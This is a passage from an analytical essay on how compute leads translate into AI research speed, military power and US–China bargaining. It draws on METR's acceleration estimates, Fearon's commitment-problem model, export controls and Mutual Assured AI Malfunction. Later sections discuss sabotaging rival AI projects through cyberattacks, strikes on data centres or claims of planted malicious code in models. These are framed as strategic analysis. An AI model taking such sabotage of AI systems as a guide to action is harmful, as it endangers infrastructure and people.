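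If people and chips are poor substitutes, the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute will also fall as the lead grows. The forum essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* borrows an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research worked like that, unlimited extra labour could make it at most six times as fast without more compute. Under the same formula, with equal weight on both inputs and equal numbers of researchers, a tenfold lead in compute would make research 2.4 times as fast and a hundredfold lead 3.9 times as fast. If the elasticity of research speed stayed at 0.5, those leads would make research 3.2 and 10 times as fast.

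AI agents do research labour and run on chips, so a lab that can hand most of its research to them can use compute for both experiments and labour. The elasticity should then rise, and duplicated work would be the main thing keeping it below one. Parrack expects a compute lead to convert more and more fully into speed for this reason. An elasticity measured on 2024 data could already be too low.

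Compute can also be wasted. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and none of the formulas above accounts for such delays.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times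 or 3 times.

The main published measurement is an index of test scores for Anthropic's models, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

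In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for these conclusions that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown how far a shortage of chips holds research back, which is close to what the elasticity measures.

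Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimated how much more researchers would have to get done to double overall progress through research alone. Capability depends partly on training compute and partly on algorithms, so they would have to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. If labour is only half of what goes into finding them, researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra estimates about tenfold for today, because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

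METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so we can't infer from the result how much slower a lab with a tenth of the chips would be. But the result does make the gap in chips more worrying for the weaker side, because if AI does much of the research, the company that can run the most copies of the best model gains the most. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

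Whether such a lead would keep growing by itself depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating, without more people or chips, if a one-point gain on a standard capability index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared, published in September 2026, is 9 percent and rising. At or above 15 percent, a head start of a few months could turn into a much longer one. A rival might not find out in time. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

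### More AI workers

Parrack puts more weight on the second use of compute. He argues that America's real advantage over China is its lead of several years in chips, rather than its few months' lead in research. If the two countries' models were equally good, a nine-to-one advantage in compute would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* makes a similar argument and compares AI systems to remote colleagues nobody has met in person.

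Parrack regards a ratio of nine to one as roughly a minimum. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and China spends half of its unit on research. An American lab could match that research with half a unit, leaving 8.5 units for American deployment against 0.5 for China's, or 17 to 1. This assumes that only one American lab matches the Chinese research. If three labs each did so separately, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

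Nine times the compute provides nine times as many workers only if both sides use the same amount of compute per job. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese companies have chosen leaner and more efficient models, perhaps sacrificing some performance. If a Chinese model needed half as much compute as an American one for the same task, the advantage in workers would drop to 4.5 to 1. The American lead is also smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, and slow adoption could waste some of the extra workers.

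Parrack considers three objections, which threaten different parts of the advantage: China might pool its compute when the United States cannot, export controls might fail, and the United States might accidentally lose its lead in models.

Pooling chips would mostly affect research. A project with all of China's chips would have roughly matched OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, closing the 3.5-fold gap between individual labs. But pooling adds no chips, so the national ratio for AI workers would not change. Pooling would also be awkward to organise, because Beijing would have to take chips from most of China's strong AI companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of these, compared with three leading American companies.

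If export controls failed, the United States' advantages in AI workers and research speed would both shrink, but the advantage in workers would shrink faster. If the national compute ratio fell from 9 to 4, the advantage in workers would also fall from 9 to 4, while the advantage in research speed would fall from 3 to 2, assuming an elasticity of 0.5.

A country could lose its lead in models through theft. Parrack calls the American lead illusory if China can take most of it overnight by stealing models or methods, and he thinks the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state. But a country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. After a perfect theft, the two countries would have equally good AI workers, but the United States would still have about nine times as many.

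### Weapons that need little compute

Arguments that compute decides military strength usually start from AI leadership in general. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the country with the strongest supply of compute will remain able to train the most advanced systems, deploy them at scale and run the experiments that lead to breakthroughs. Some military work fits this argument well. Thousands of copies of a model can look for flaws in different programs at once, and Parrack suggests that the United States could field several AI defenders for each Chinese AI attacker. Faster science could also help weapons research, which might affect nuclear deterrence.

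In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that this reasoning leaves out many of the weapons that matter. Ukraine's armed forces are using models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A 2023 American executive order set special rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than a small targeting model would use.

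These systems need little computing power, even in large numbers. If each drone's computer has a fourteenth of the processing power of an H200, the computers for a million drones would match about 71,000 H100s, which is under 4 percent of what China probably had at the end of 2025. None of the compute ratios proposed so far would stop a large country from building these drones.

Gupta and Reddie's cases show that a state far behind in chips can still get AI weapons worth having, but they do not show that more compute would add nothing. They do not compare forces that had a lot of compute with forces that had little, and a dataset is not a working weapon. Both sides of the dispute may be right about different tasks. Performance at recognising a ship in a photograph has a natural limit, which a small model can get close to, whereas searching an enemy's networks for weaknesses may have no limit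 in sight. A follower could then be nearly equal at sea and badly outmatched in cyberspace, and a single index of "military AI" would hide the difference.

### Why the lag is shorter than the gap in chips suggests

Without any copying, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 20 months behind. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late has four times the chips the leader had at the same stage. If the leader used half of its compute to make some progress, the later lab can repeat that progress with one eighth of its own. By the same logic, a lab that always has a tenth of the leader's compute reaches each milestone after the roughly 20 months its own stock takes to grow tenfold. The elasticity doesn't affect this lag, because both labs follow the same path at different dates. Astral Codex Ten's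 *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a similar rule of thumb, in which ten times the compute is worth one to two years.

Late-2026 estimates of China's actual lag are shorter. In October, Parrack put it at a few months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

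Other sources give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10 to 15 percent on average over the year before May 2026, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October it was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. These numbers are consistent with a lag of several months. A 3 percent gap equals three months if the best models gain one percent a month on a test, and ten months if they have nearly mastered the test and gain only 0.3 percent a month.

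Comparisons of public models also leave out the models American companies have not released. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from 1.7 to 1.9 once it included recent internal models. Good tests are also running short, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. The lag in public models is roughly three to nine months, and the lag behind the best private models is probably longer.

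Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and models to followers, could explain why the lag is much shorter than 20 months. Epoch AI considers whether a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could make up for the shortfall by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or learning from the leader's models.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs can out-invent richer ones, because testing new ideas takes compute and richer labs can pay more for talent. Poorer labs gain more from copying methods. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leader keeps improving its models while a follower trains its copy, and American labs can copy Chinese methods too.

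Distillation looks like the most useful of the three. A developer can distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Small distilled models are much less capable than the original, however. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

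That guess fits the observed lag fairly well. If distillation made a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold gap would shrink to an effective 3.3, and the predicted lag would fall from 20 months to about ten. If it went five times as far, the lag would be six months. The match could be luck, because compute may not double every six months on both sides, but it suggests that the American lead depends heavily on how well American companies protect their models. A successful crackdown on distillation could add months to the lag even if neither side's supply of chips changed.

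Open-weight models spread capability further. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run the models or continue training them. A country with no leading lab is then only as far behind the frontier as the best open model, and Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant amount. Countries that rely on open models differ mostly in how many copies they can run. This could change quickly because it depends on whether a few companies keep releasing open models. Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, and Meta has wavered.

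### Studies that could estimate the conversion

The easiest study would regress model lag on the compute ratio. Each quarter, researchers would record how many months each developer trailed the leader and compare that with the ratio of the leader's compute to the developer's a year earlier. They could measure capability on a common scale that combines many tests, like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If nothing diffused and compute doubled every six months, each doubling of the ratio would add six months to the lag. If copying were instant and free, a doubling would add nothing. The slope would therefore measure how much of a compute lead remains after diffusion.

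More compute can help produce better models, but better models also attract the customers and investors who pay for chips, so causation runs in both directions. Policy is another confounder. If Washington tightens export controls when China seems to be catching up, short lags between American and Chinese models will precede high ratios of American to Chinese compute, making compute look less important than it is. The followers' speed also depends on the leader's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing the leading American labs would slow China too, since it would have less to distil or steal. A sudden change in access to compute would provide a cleaner test, and the November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad may be one such change. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that had rented heavily with those that had not, although a crackdown on distillation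 in the same months would make the effect of the limits harder to isolate.

To estimate the elasticity itself, a laboratory would have to vary compute deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour and experiment compute across a company's teams, or asking managers what they would expect if these changed. Suppose a company gave half of its 40 research teams twice their usual compute for three months. With an elasticity of 0.5, those teams would make 41 percent more progress, compared with 23 percent at 0.3 and 62 percent at 0.7. Forty teams might not be enough to distinguish these values, since some teams make far more progress than others for reasons unrelated to compute. Teams also share what they find, so the other 20 teams would benefit from the extra compute too. And if two companies or two countries duplicate each other's work, an experiment inside one company won't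 measure that duplication, so its estimate will be too high for a whole state.

Researchers could repeat the experiment far more cheaply with AI agents. *TasteVal* (2026) already measures how efficiently AI researchers use a budget of experiments. In one test, a version of Claude that had to keep thinking between experiments was 1.38 times as efficient, with a 95 percent interval of 0.86 to 2.18, at 53 percent more total cost. Giving the same agents one, four and sixteen times the experimental compute would trace the curve for small research problems. Improvements that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, so researchers would still have to check a few results at full scale.

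Regulation may offer the best opportunity to measure how compute affects research speed across whole companies. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose audited disclosures of how each AI company divides its compute. Their example company cuts the share it spends on improving capabilities from 64 percent to 19 percent. Its research would slow to 69 percent of its former speed if the elasticity of research speed to compute were 0.3, to 54 percent if it were 0.5, and to 43 percent if it were 0.7. The company would presumably drop its least promising experiments first, so the measured slowdown would understate the effect of a random cut.

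To settle the dispute over weapons, researchers need to test military tasks at fixed compute budgets. Teams would get the same data and deadline but one, ten or a hundred units of compute, and each would try to identify camouflaged vehicles in aerial images, break into a practice network or plan the supply of a brigade. If a hundred times the compute raised the score on vehicles from 90 to 93 percent but let a team find eight times as many flaws in the network, Gupta and Reddie would be right about targeting and their opponents about cyber operations. Gupta and Reddie want continually updated tests that cover data and algorithms as well as compute. Data and algorithms are the main confounders. For example, a team with secret radar images may beat one with ten times the chips. Opponents in a real war also adapt, for instance by changing their camouflage. The side with more compute may be able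 to retrain its models sooner, and a one-off test would miss that advantage.

Pre-trained models would also be a problem. A team that starts with an open-weight model benefits from all the compute the developer used to train it, even if the team itself uses a single graphics card. The organisers should record both the developer's compute and the team's own, and run some trials in which teams have to train their models from scratch.

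## Bargaining when one side's compute is growing faster

Even if a compute lead becomes a military lead, the two states can still make a deal. War destroys things both sides want, so some settlement would usually leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes fail to reach one.

He imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. These splits form the bargaining range, which is $40 wide here, equal to the players' combined cost of fighting.

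Now suppose one player is much stronger and would win 80 percent of the time. War is worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other, so both players would still prefer any split that gives the stronger one between $60 and $100. The weaker player gets a worse deal than before, but would do no better by fighting. By the same logic, a large gap in compute does not in itself give either state a reason to attack.

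Fearon argues that two things can stop rational states from settling. One is that each side may have private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate or hide it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a side cannot bind itself not to exploit greater power later. He also considers disputes over things nobody can divide, but thinks states can usually get around these with payments or concessions on other issues.

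### When a growing gap makes attack worthwhile

A state whose compute is growing faster than its rival's may want to promise that it will not abuse its future strength. Once it is stronger, though, it will want better terms, and no court can hold it to the promise. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise not to.

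To find out when attacking pays, set the value of everything in dispute, now and in future, to 1. The declining state's choice then depends on four numbers:

- q1 is its chance of winning a war now.
- q2 is its chance of winning after the balance of power has shifted.
- c is what a war would cost it, as a share of the total value.
- d is the discount factor, the weight it gives to everything after the shift.

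War now is worth q1 − c. If the declining state waits, the best it can hope for is that the rising state hands over everything until the shift arrives, which is worth 1 − d. After that, the rising state will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is worth d(q2 − c). The declining state therefore attacks if:

q1 − c > (1 − d) + d(q2 − c)

Suppose q1 is 0.5, c is 0.2 and d is 0.9. War now is worth 0.3 to the state, and having everything until the shift is worth 0.1. The state attacks if q2 is below about 0.42, which is about eight percentage points less than its current chance of winning.

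If the gap is stable, q1 and q2 are equal and the condition simplifies to q1 > 1 + c, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. So even a state with a 5 percent chance of winning has no reason to attack if its chances are not getting worse.

The speed of the change also matters. If the state's chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.3 in one period, it attacks. If the chance falls by 0.05 in each of four periods, war now is worth 0.3 to the state and waiting is worth up to 0.325, so it waits. It also waits at every later step, even though the total decline is the same.

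More warning makes an attack less attractive. If leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, d is 0.9 when the shift is a year away and 0.73 when it is three years away.

| Time until the shift | d | Attacks if its later chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 1 year | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 2 years | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 3 years | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| About 3.4 years or more | 0.70 or less | never |

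When d is 0.7, the formula gives a threshold of 0.20. But at that point a later war would be worth nothing to the declining state, and a peaceful settlement cannot leave it with less than nothing. Further decline makes no difference, so the state never gains by attacking.

No government would hand over everything in dispute in the meantime. If the rising state can offer only half of it, the threshold for a shift one year away rises from 0.42 to 0.48, and almost any decline gives the other state a reason to attack.

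In the version of the model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining state makes the later offers, so it has to give the rising state only what that state could get by fighting, and it keeps whatever peace saves. With the numbers above, and if the rising state would also lose 0.2 by fighting, the declining state attacks only if q2 is below about 0.02. Powell's general rule is that war follows when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. The prediction therefore depends heavily on who would set the terms after the shift, and researchers cannot infer that from chip counts.

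Powell also describes how a stable gap can cause war. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight if it expects to spend more on deterrence over the long run than it would lose in a war.

### Which numbers compute data could improve

Compute data could help estimate three of the four numbers. Today's compute ratio is weak evidence about q1. Chip orders, planned data centres and export rules are evidence about q2. Construction schedules help estimate d because they indicate how soon the shift will come.

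Compute data do little to help estimate the cost of war, c, but a rough estimate may be enough. Raising c from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the one-year threshold only from 0.42 to 0.41, because the declining state expects to be pushed down to its war value later anyway. Once c reaches 0.4, the declining state never attacks. For a nuclear war, c would probably be far higher than 0.4, which is consistent with Fearon's later confidence in nuclear deterrence.

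It is hard to convert a compute forecast into a chance of winning a war. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of American technology controls, estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, from 6 to 12. If the elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.5, American research would go from about 2.4 times as fast as China's to about 3.5 times as fast. Nobody has estimated how much that would change China's chance of winning a war, and in the worked example a difference of a few percentage points decides whether China attacks.

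*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that large and rapid economic shifts are also very rare. AI might produce one, but both countries' compute is growing quickly, and only a change in their relative position matters to this argument.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The formula assumes that the winner of the war keeps everything permanently. If China destroyed American data centres, the United States would still have its engineers and chip designs and could rebuild. An attack that only delays the shift is worth less than the formula implies, so the thresholds above probably overstate the danger.

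### Trading away part of the advantage

The rising state could also give up some of its future power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows that, in its basic model, a shift in power never leads to war if two fully informed states can bargain over the sources of their power, however large or fast the shift is. In the eighteenth century, for example, France kept its navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

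Compute suits this kind of deal better than most sources of power because a state can hand over or switch off almost any number of chips, but it can't hand over morale or experience. However, chips also earn money, so a state that gives them up loses income. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and the United States might be equally unwilling to give up data centres. A deal may also fail if capability jumps at some threshold, because any concession by the leader would be either too small to reassure its rival or so large that it left the leader vulnerable.

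A rising state that cares little about the future will resist large concessions today. Chadefaux suggests that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. If American compute keeps growing faster than Chinese compute, the United States and China will be such a pair. But he cautions that nobody can directly observe how patient a government is.

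### Showing strength without giving it away

Private information can cause war even when the balance of power is stable. If both players in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts and could have prepared if it had explained how it planned to win.

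Governments have difficulty proving how capable their AI is without losing some of their advantage. A state can let a rival's satellites photograph its data centres, but the buildings reveal little about the models running inside. To prove that a model can break into the rival's military networks, the state would have to reveal a flaw in them, which the rival would then fix. Publishing a research method lets the rival copy it, and releasing a model lets the rival train its own model on the outputs. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it redacted METR's evidence about Anthropic's rate of progress for fear of helping competitors.

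A state can prove how many chips it has more easily than it can prove what it uses them for. A chip count would be enough for bargaining if everyone agreed on how compute turns into capability, but estimates of the research elasticity, meaning how much research speeds up as compute grows, are mostly guesses. Two governments could agree that the compute ratio is ten to one and still disagree about whether the leader's research is twice or five times as fast.

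Fearon himself doubts that secrets about military strength often cause wars. If they did, leaders would lower their estimates of winning when an opponent refused to back down, and he knows of no clear case of this in the diplomatic record. He thinks disagreements about strength may arise more often because the evidence is complicated and hard to interpret. If so, better research on how compute affects military strength could help more than better spying.

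Better information can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A weaker state might likewise have a reason to attack if it learned that its rival's lead was growing faster than it had thought.

### Promising restraint

Superintelligence would make the commitment problem especially severe. States keep promises partly because other states can punish them for breaking them, for example by cutting off trade. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such punishments. Its rivals might welcome a share of the wealth from superintelligence, yet still consider war because they had no guarantee of getting it.

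*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest) uses four signalling games to study how the United States, as the leader, could reassure a rival. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. The leader chooses a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The rival would rather fight a war than be exploited. The games differ in when the signal reduces the leader's payoff.

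| Type of cost | When the leader pays | Can it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it exploits its advantage | Yes, if the cost at least equals the gain from exploitation |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it holds back | Yes, on the same condition |

Sunk costs fail because an aggressive leader has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a restrained one. It will accept any sunk cost that a restrained leader would accept, wait until it has the advantage and then use it. Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they make exploitation unprofitable, although in the basic games they do not reveal which kind of leader the rival faces.

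The penalty for breaking a promise would have to be enormous, because one that looks large today may look trivial to a state that powerful AI has made much richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states may no longer be able to punish the state that broke it.

The type shift problem is that a restrained government can become aggressive or lose an election to an aggressive one. The rival holds back from war only if the chance of such a change is no more than the harm from war divided by the harm from being exploited. It tolerates a chance of up to 20 percent if exploitation would be five times as bad as war, but only 5 percent if exploitation would be 20 times as bad. A penalty large enough to deter even an aggressive government would also solve this problem, because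 it would no longer matter who was in power.

One of the more speculative proposals in *Demonstrating Restraint* is for the United States to offer compute as a hostage by putting many of its chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike money in escrow, the chips would stay useful, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. But an American government with overwhelming power might take them back, and losing them might not be enough to deter it from breaking its promise.

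A state can demonstrate restraint more easily when its rival is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then exploit it. The overall chance of exploitation is 12.5 percent, below the 20 percent limit in the first example. Modest measures might keep it there. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. They admit that some of these steps could backfire by leading rivals to think new weapons are on the way.

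### Access to compute as leverage

A state that controls the supply of compute can use it in bargaining without threatening force. It can deny compute to a rival to keep it weaker, or sell compute so that the rival becomes dependent and has something to lose. Rhodium Group finds support for both strategies in Washington. Supporters of denial want to protect the American lead while it lasts, and their opponents argue that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance.

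The American rule on renting compute to Chinese companies, which took effect on 19 November 2026, leans towards denial. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, one data centre can rent out up to 12 million units of total processing performance without a licence. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. By Nvidia's specifications, the limit equals about 760 H100s. The 2,000 B200s that ByteDance gained access to in Norway would be about six times the limit. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites, and those already over it have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

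The same rule affects countries that are not rivals of the United States. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned users. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Malaysian customers may still get plenty of compute, but more of it will come from companies that Washington can order to stop supplying it. When BIS announced the rule, it said it also wants to promote American technology worldwide, which would increase this dependence.

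China is preparing its own AI export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that an October draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, but Beijing could presumably cut off that access later. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it would give Beijing little leverage over countries that run existing open models on their own chips.

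### When denial wins concessions

Denying a state compute can win a concession only if that state knows what to concede and believes that conceding will restore its access. BIS asked nothing of China when it announced the November rule. If the real US aim is to stay ahead, there may be nothing China could offer to regain access, and its best response is to build its own supply.

Even a clear offer may not be credible. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a one-in-three chance each year that Washington will cut it off again. Restored access would then last three years on average, which may be too short to justify giving up a domestic chip industry. Monteiro and Debs describe earlier research which found that trade may support peace only when states do not fear being cut off. Beijing's reluctance to approve large-scale imports of Nvidia's H200s suggests it already sees dependence as a danger.

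Small countries have fewer alternatives to American chips. Malaysia cannot easily replace Nvidia, so it has more reason to accept American conditions, such as checks on who rents its data centres. Threats to cut off compute should therefore work best on states that could never have become rivals in chipmaking.

For China, Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much depends on domestic production.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
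|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strictly enforce controls on chips and rentals | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But suppose strict enforcement makes China expand production quickly, while allowing access keeps that growth slow. Then the ratio of US to Chinese compute reaches 5 in 2030 under either policy, falling steeply from 12 with strict enforcement or gently from 7 with access.

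Under Fearon's model, the steep path is more dangerous because China would be the declining state while the ratio rose to 12, and the United States would be the declining state as it fell back to 5. But if China expected to recover by 2030, it would have less reason to attack in 2027. Building its own chips would weaken Washington's leverage, but it could also make China more willing to wait.

### Predictions that researchers could test

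If the commitment problem drives conflict over compute, hostile acts should depend more on expected changes in the compute ratio than on its current size. A ratio expected to rise from 6 to 12 within a year should be more dangerous than a steady ratio of 20. If steady ratios of 20 produced just as many crises, the commitment problem would explain little about conflict over compute. The risk should also peak after a government learns that a shift is coming and before the new chips are running.

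Unexpected advances in AI could help researchers tell whether wars come mainly from disagreements about strength or from fear of future weakness. Suppose a laboratory unexpectedly demonstrates a far better model, and outsiders can verify what it does. If disagreements are the main cause, relations should improve once both governments accept the evidence. If fear is the main cause, the demonstration should make the weaker government more hostile, especially if it suggests that the lead will keep growing.

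The theory predicts that export controls will win more concessions when the supplier states what it wants and has restored access after past disputes. Open-ended controls should lead to more spending on domestic chips, mainly in countries large enough to support an industry. Researchers could compare China with the five countries in the November rule, although these differ from China in many ways besides size.

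Historical data will provide few direct tests, because large and rapid shifts are rare. Chadefaux adds that states often limit their own growth to avoid provoking a rival, so a dataset of crises would miss many cases in which bargaining worked. Researchers could avoid this problem by running wargames that assign the compute ratio and its growth rate at random. Half the players might face a ratio that stays at 12, and the other half one rising from 6 to 12. Fearon's theory predicts more attacks in the second group, even though its players start less far behind.

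## Deterrence and the temptation to attack a rival's compute

A state that fears a rival's growing lead in computing power could attack the data centres and chip factories behind it. Acquiring more chips therefore makes a state both more threatening and more exposed to attack. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That share helps explain why rivals might feel threatened, but it doesn't measure how easily they could destroy the clusters. Chips kept at five sites are a much easier target than the same number spread over 500.

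### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argued that this vulnerability could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will disable the project, by covert cyberattack if they can and by striking data centres if they must. Every state expects this, so none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will behave this way by default, and they want governments to make the arrangement more stable.

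MAIM works only under three conditions, all of which critics doubt: rivals can see a dangerous project in time, their attacks set it back far enough to matter, and those attacks do not start a wider war.

Large data centres are visible. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that they draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed, known addresses. But to decide whether to attack, a rival also has to know how close the models inside are to superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr doubts that intelligence on this would ever be good enough to justify a war. Mazarr also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields.

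Oscar Delaney of IAPS collects replies to such objections. One is that deterrence can work without a clear line. Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would get a plane shot down. Another is that China could start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show Washington what China would not tolerate before anyone fired a missile. The comparison with NATO is imperfect, though, because a mistaken strike on another country's data centres could do far more harm than the loss of a plane. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

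Supporters of MAIM hope to make rival projects easier to judge. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that states use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand transparency. For example, an AI system might inspect a rival's code and report only whether the project complied with an agreement. Such inspections could reduce mistakes, but a state would gain that access only if its threat were credible.

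Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A determined victim might also move its work underground or train models across many sites. Delaney replies that these defences take a lot of time and money, which could let the rival catch up. Sabotage could also slow a project without destroying any chips. If China merely claimed to have planted malicious code in an American model, the US military might hesitate to rely on it.

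Avoiding escalation is the hardest condition to meet. The same data centres serve the economy and the armed forces, so the victim may see a limited attack as the start of a war. Delaney thinks an American government might still prefer a negotiated slowdown to a world war, especially if China offered to slow down too. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first.

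Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with China as the attacker. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months and, given that delay, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 percent. It would be 15 percent if each estimate were ten percentage points lower, and 39 percent if each were ten points higher. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but the second can be partly checked because it depends on how much delay an attack could cause.

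### How much time an attack would buy

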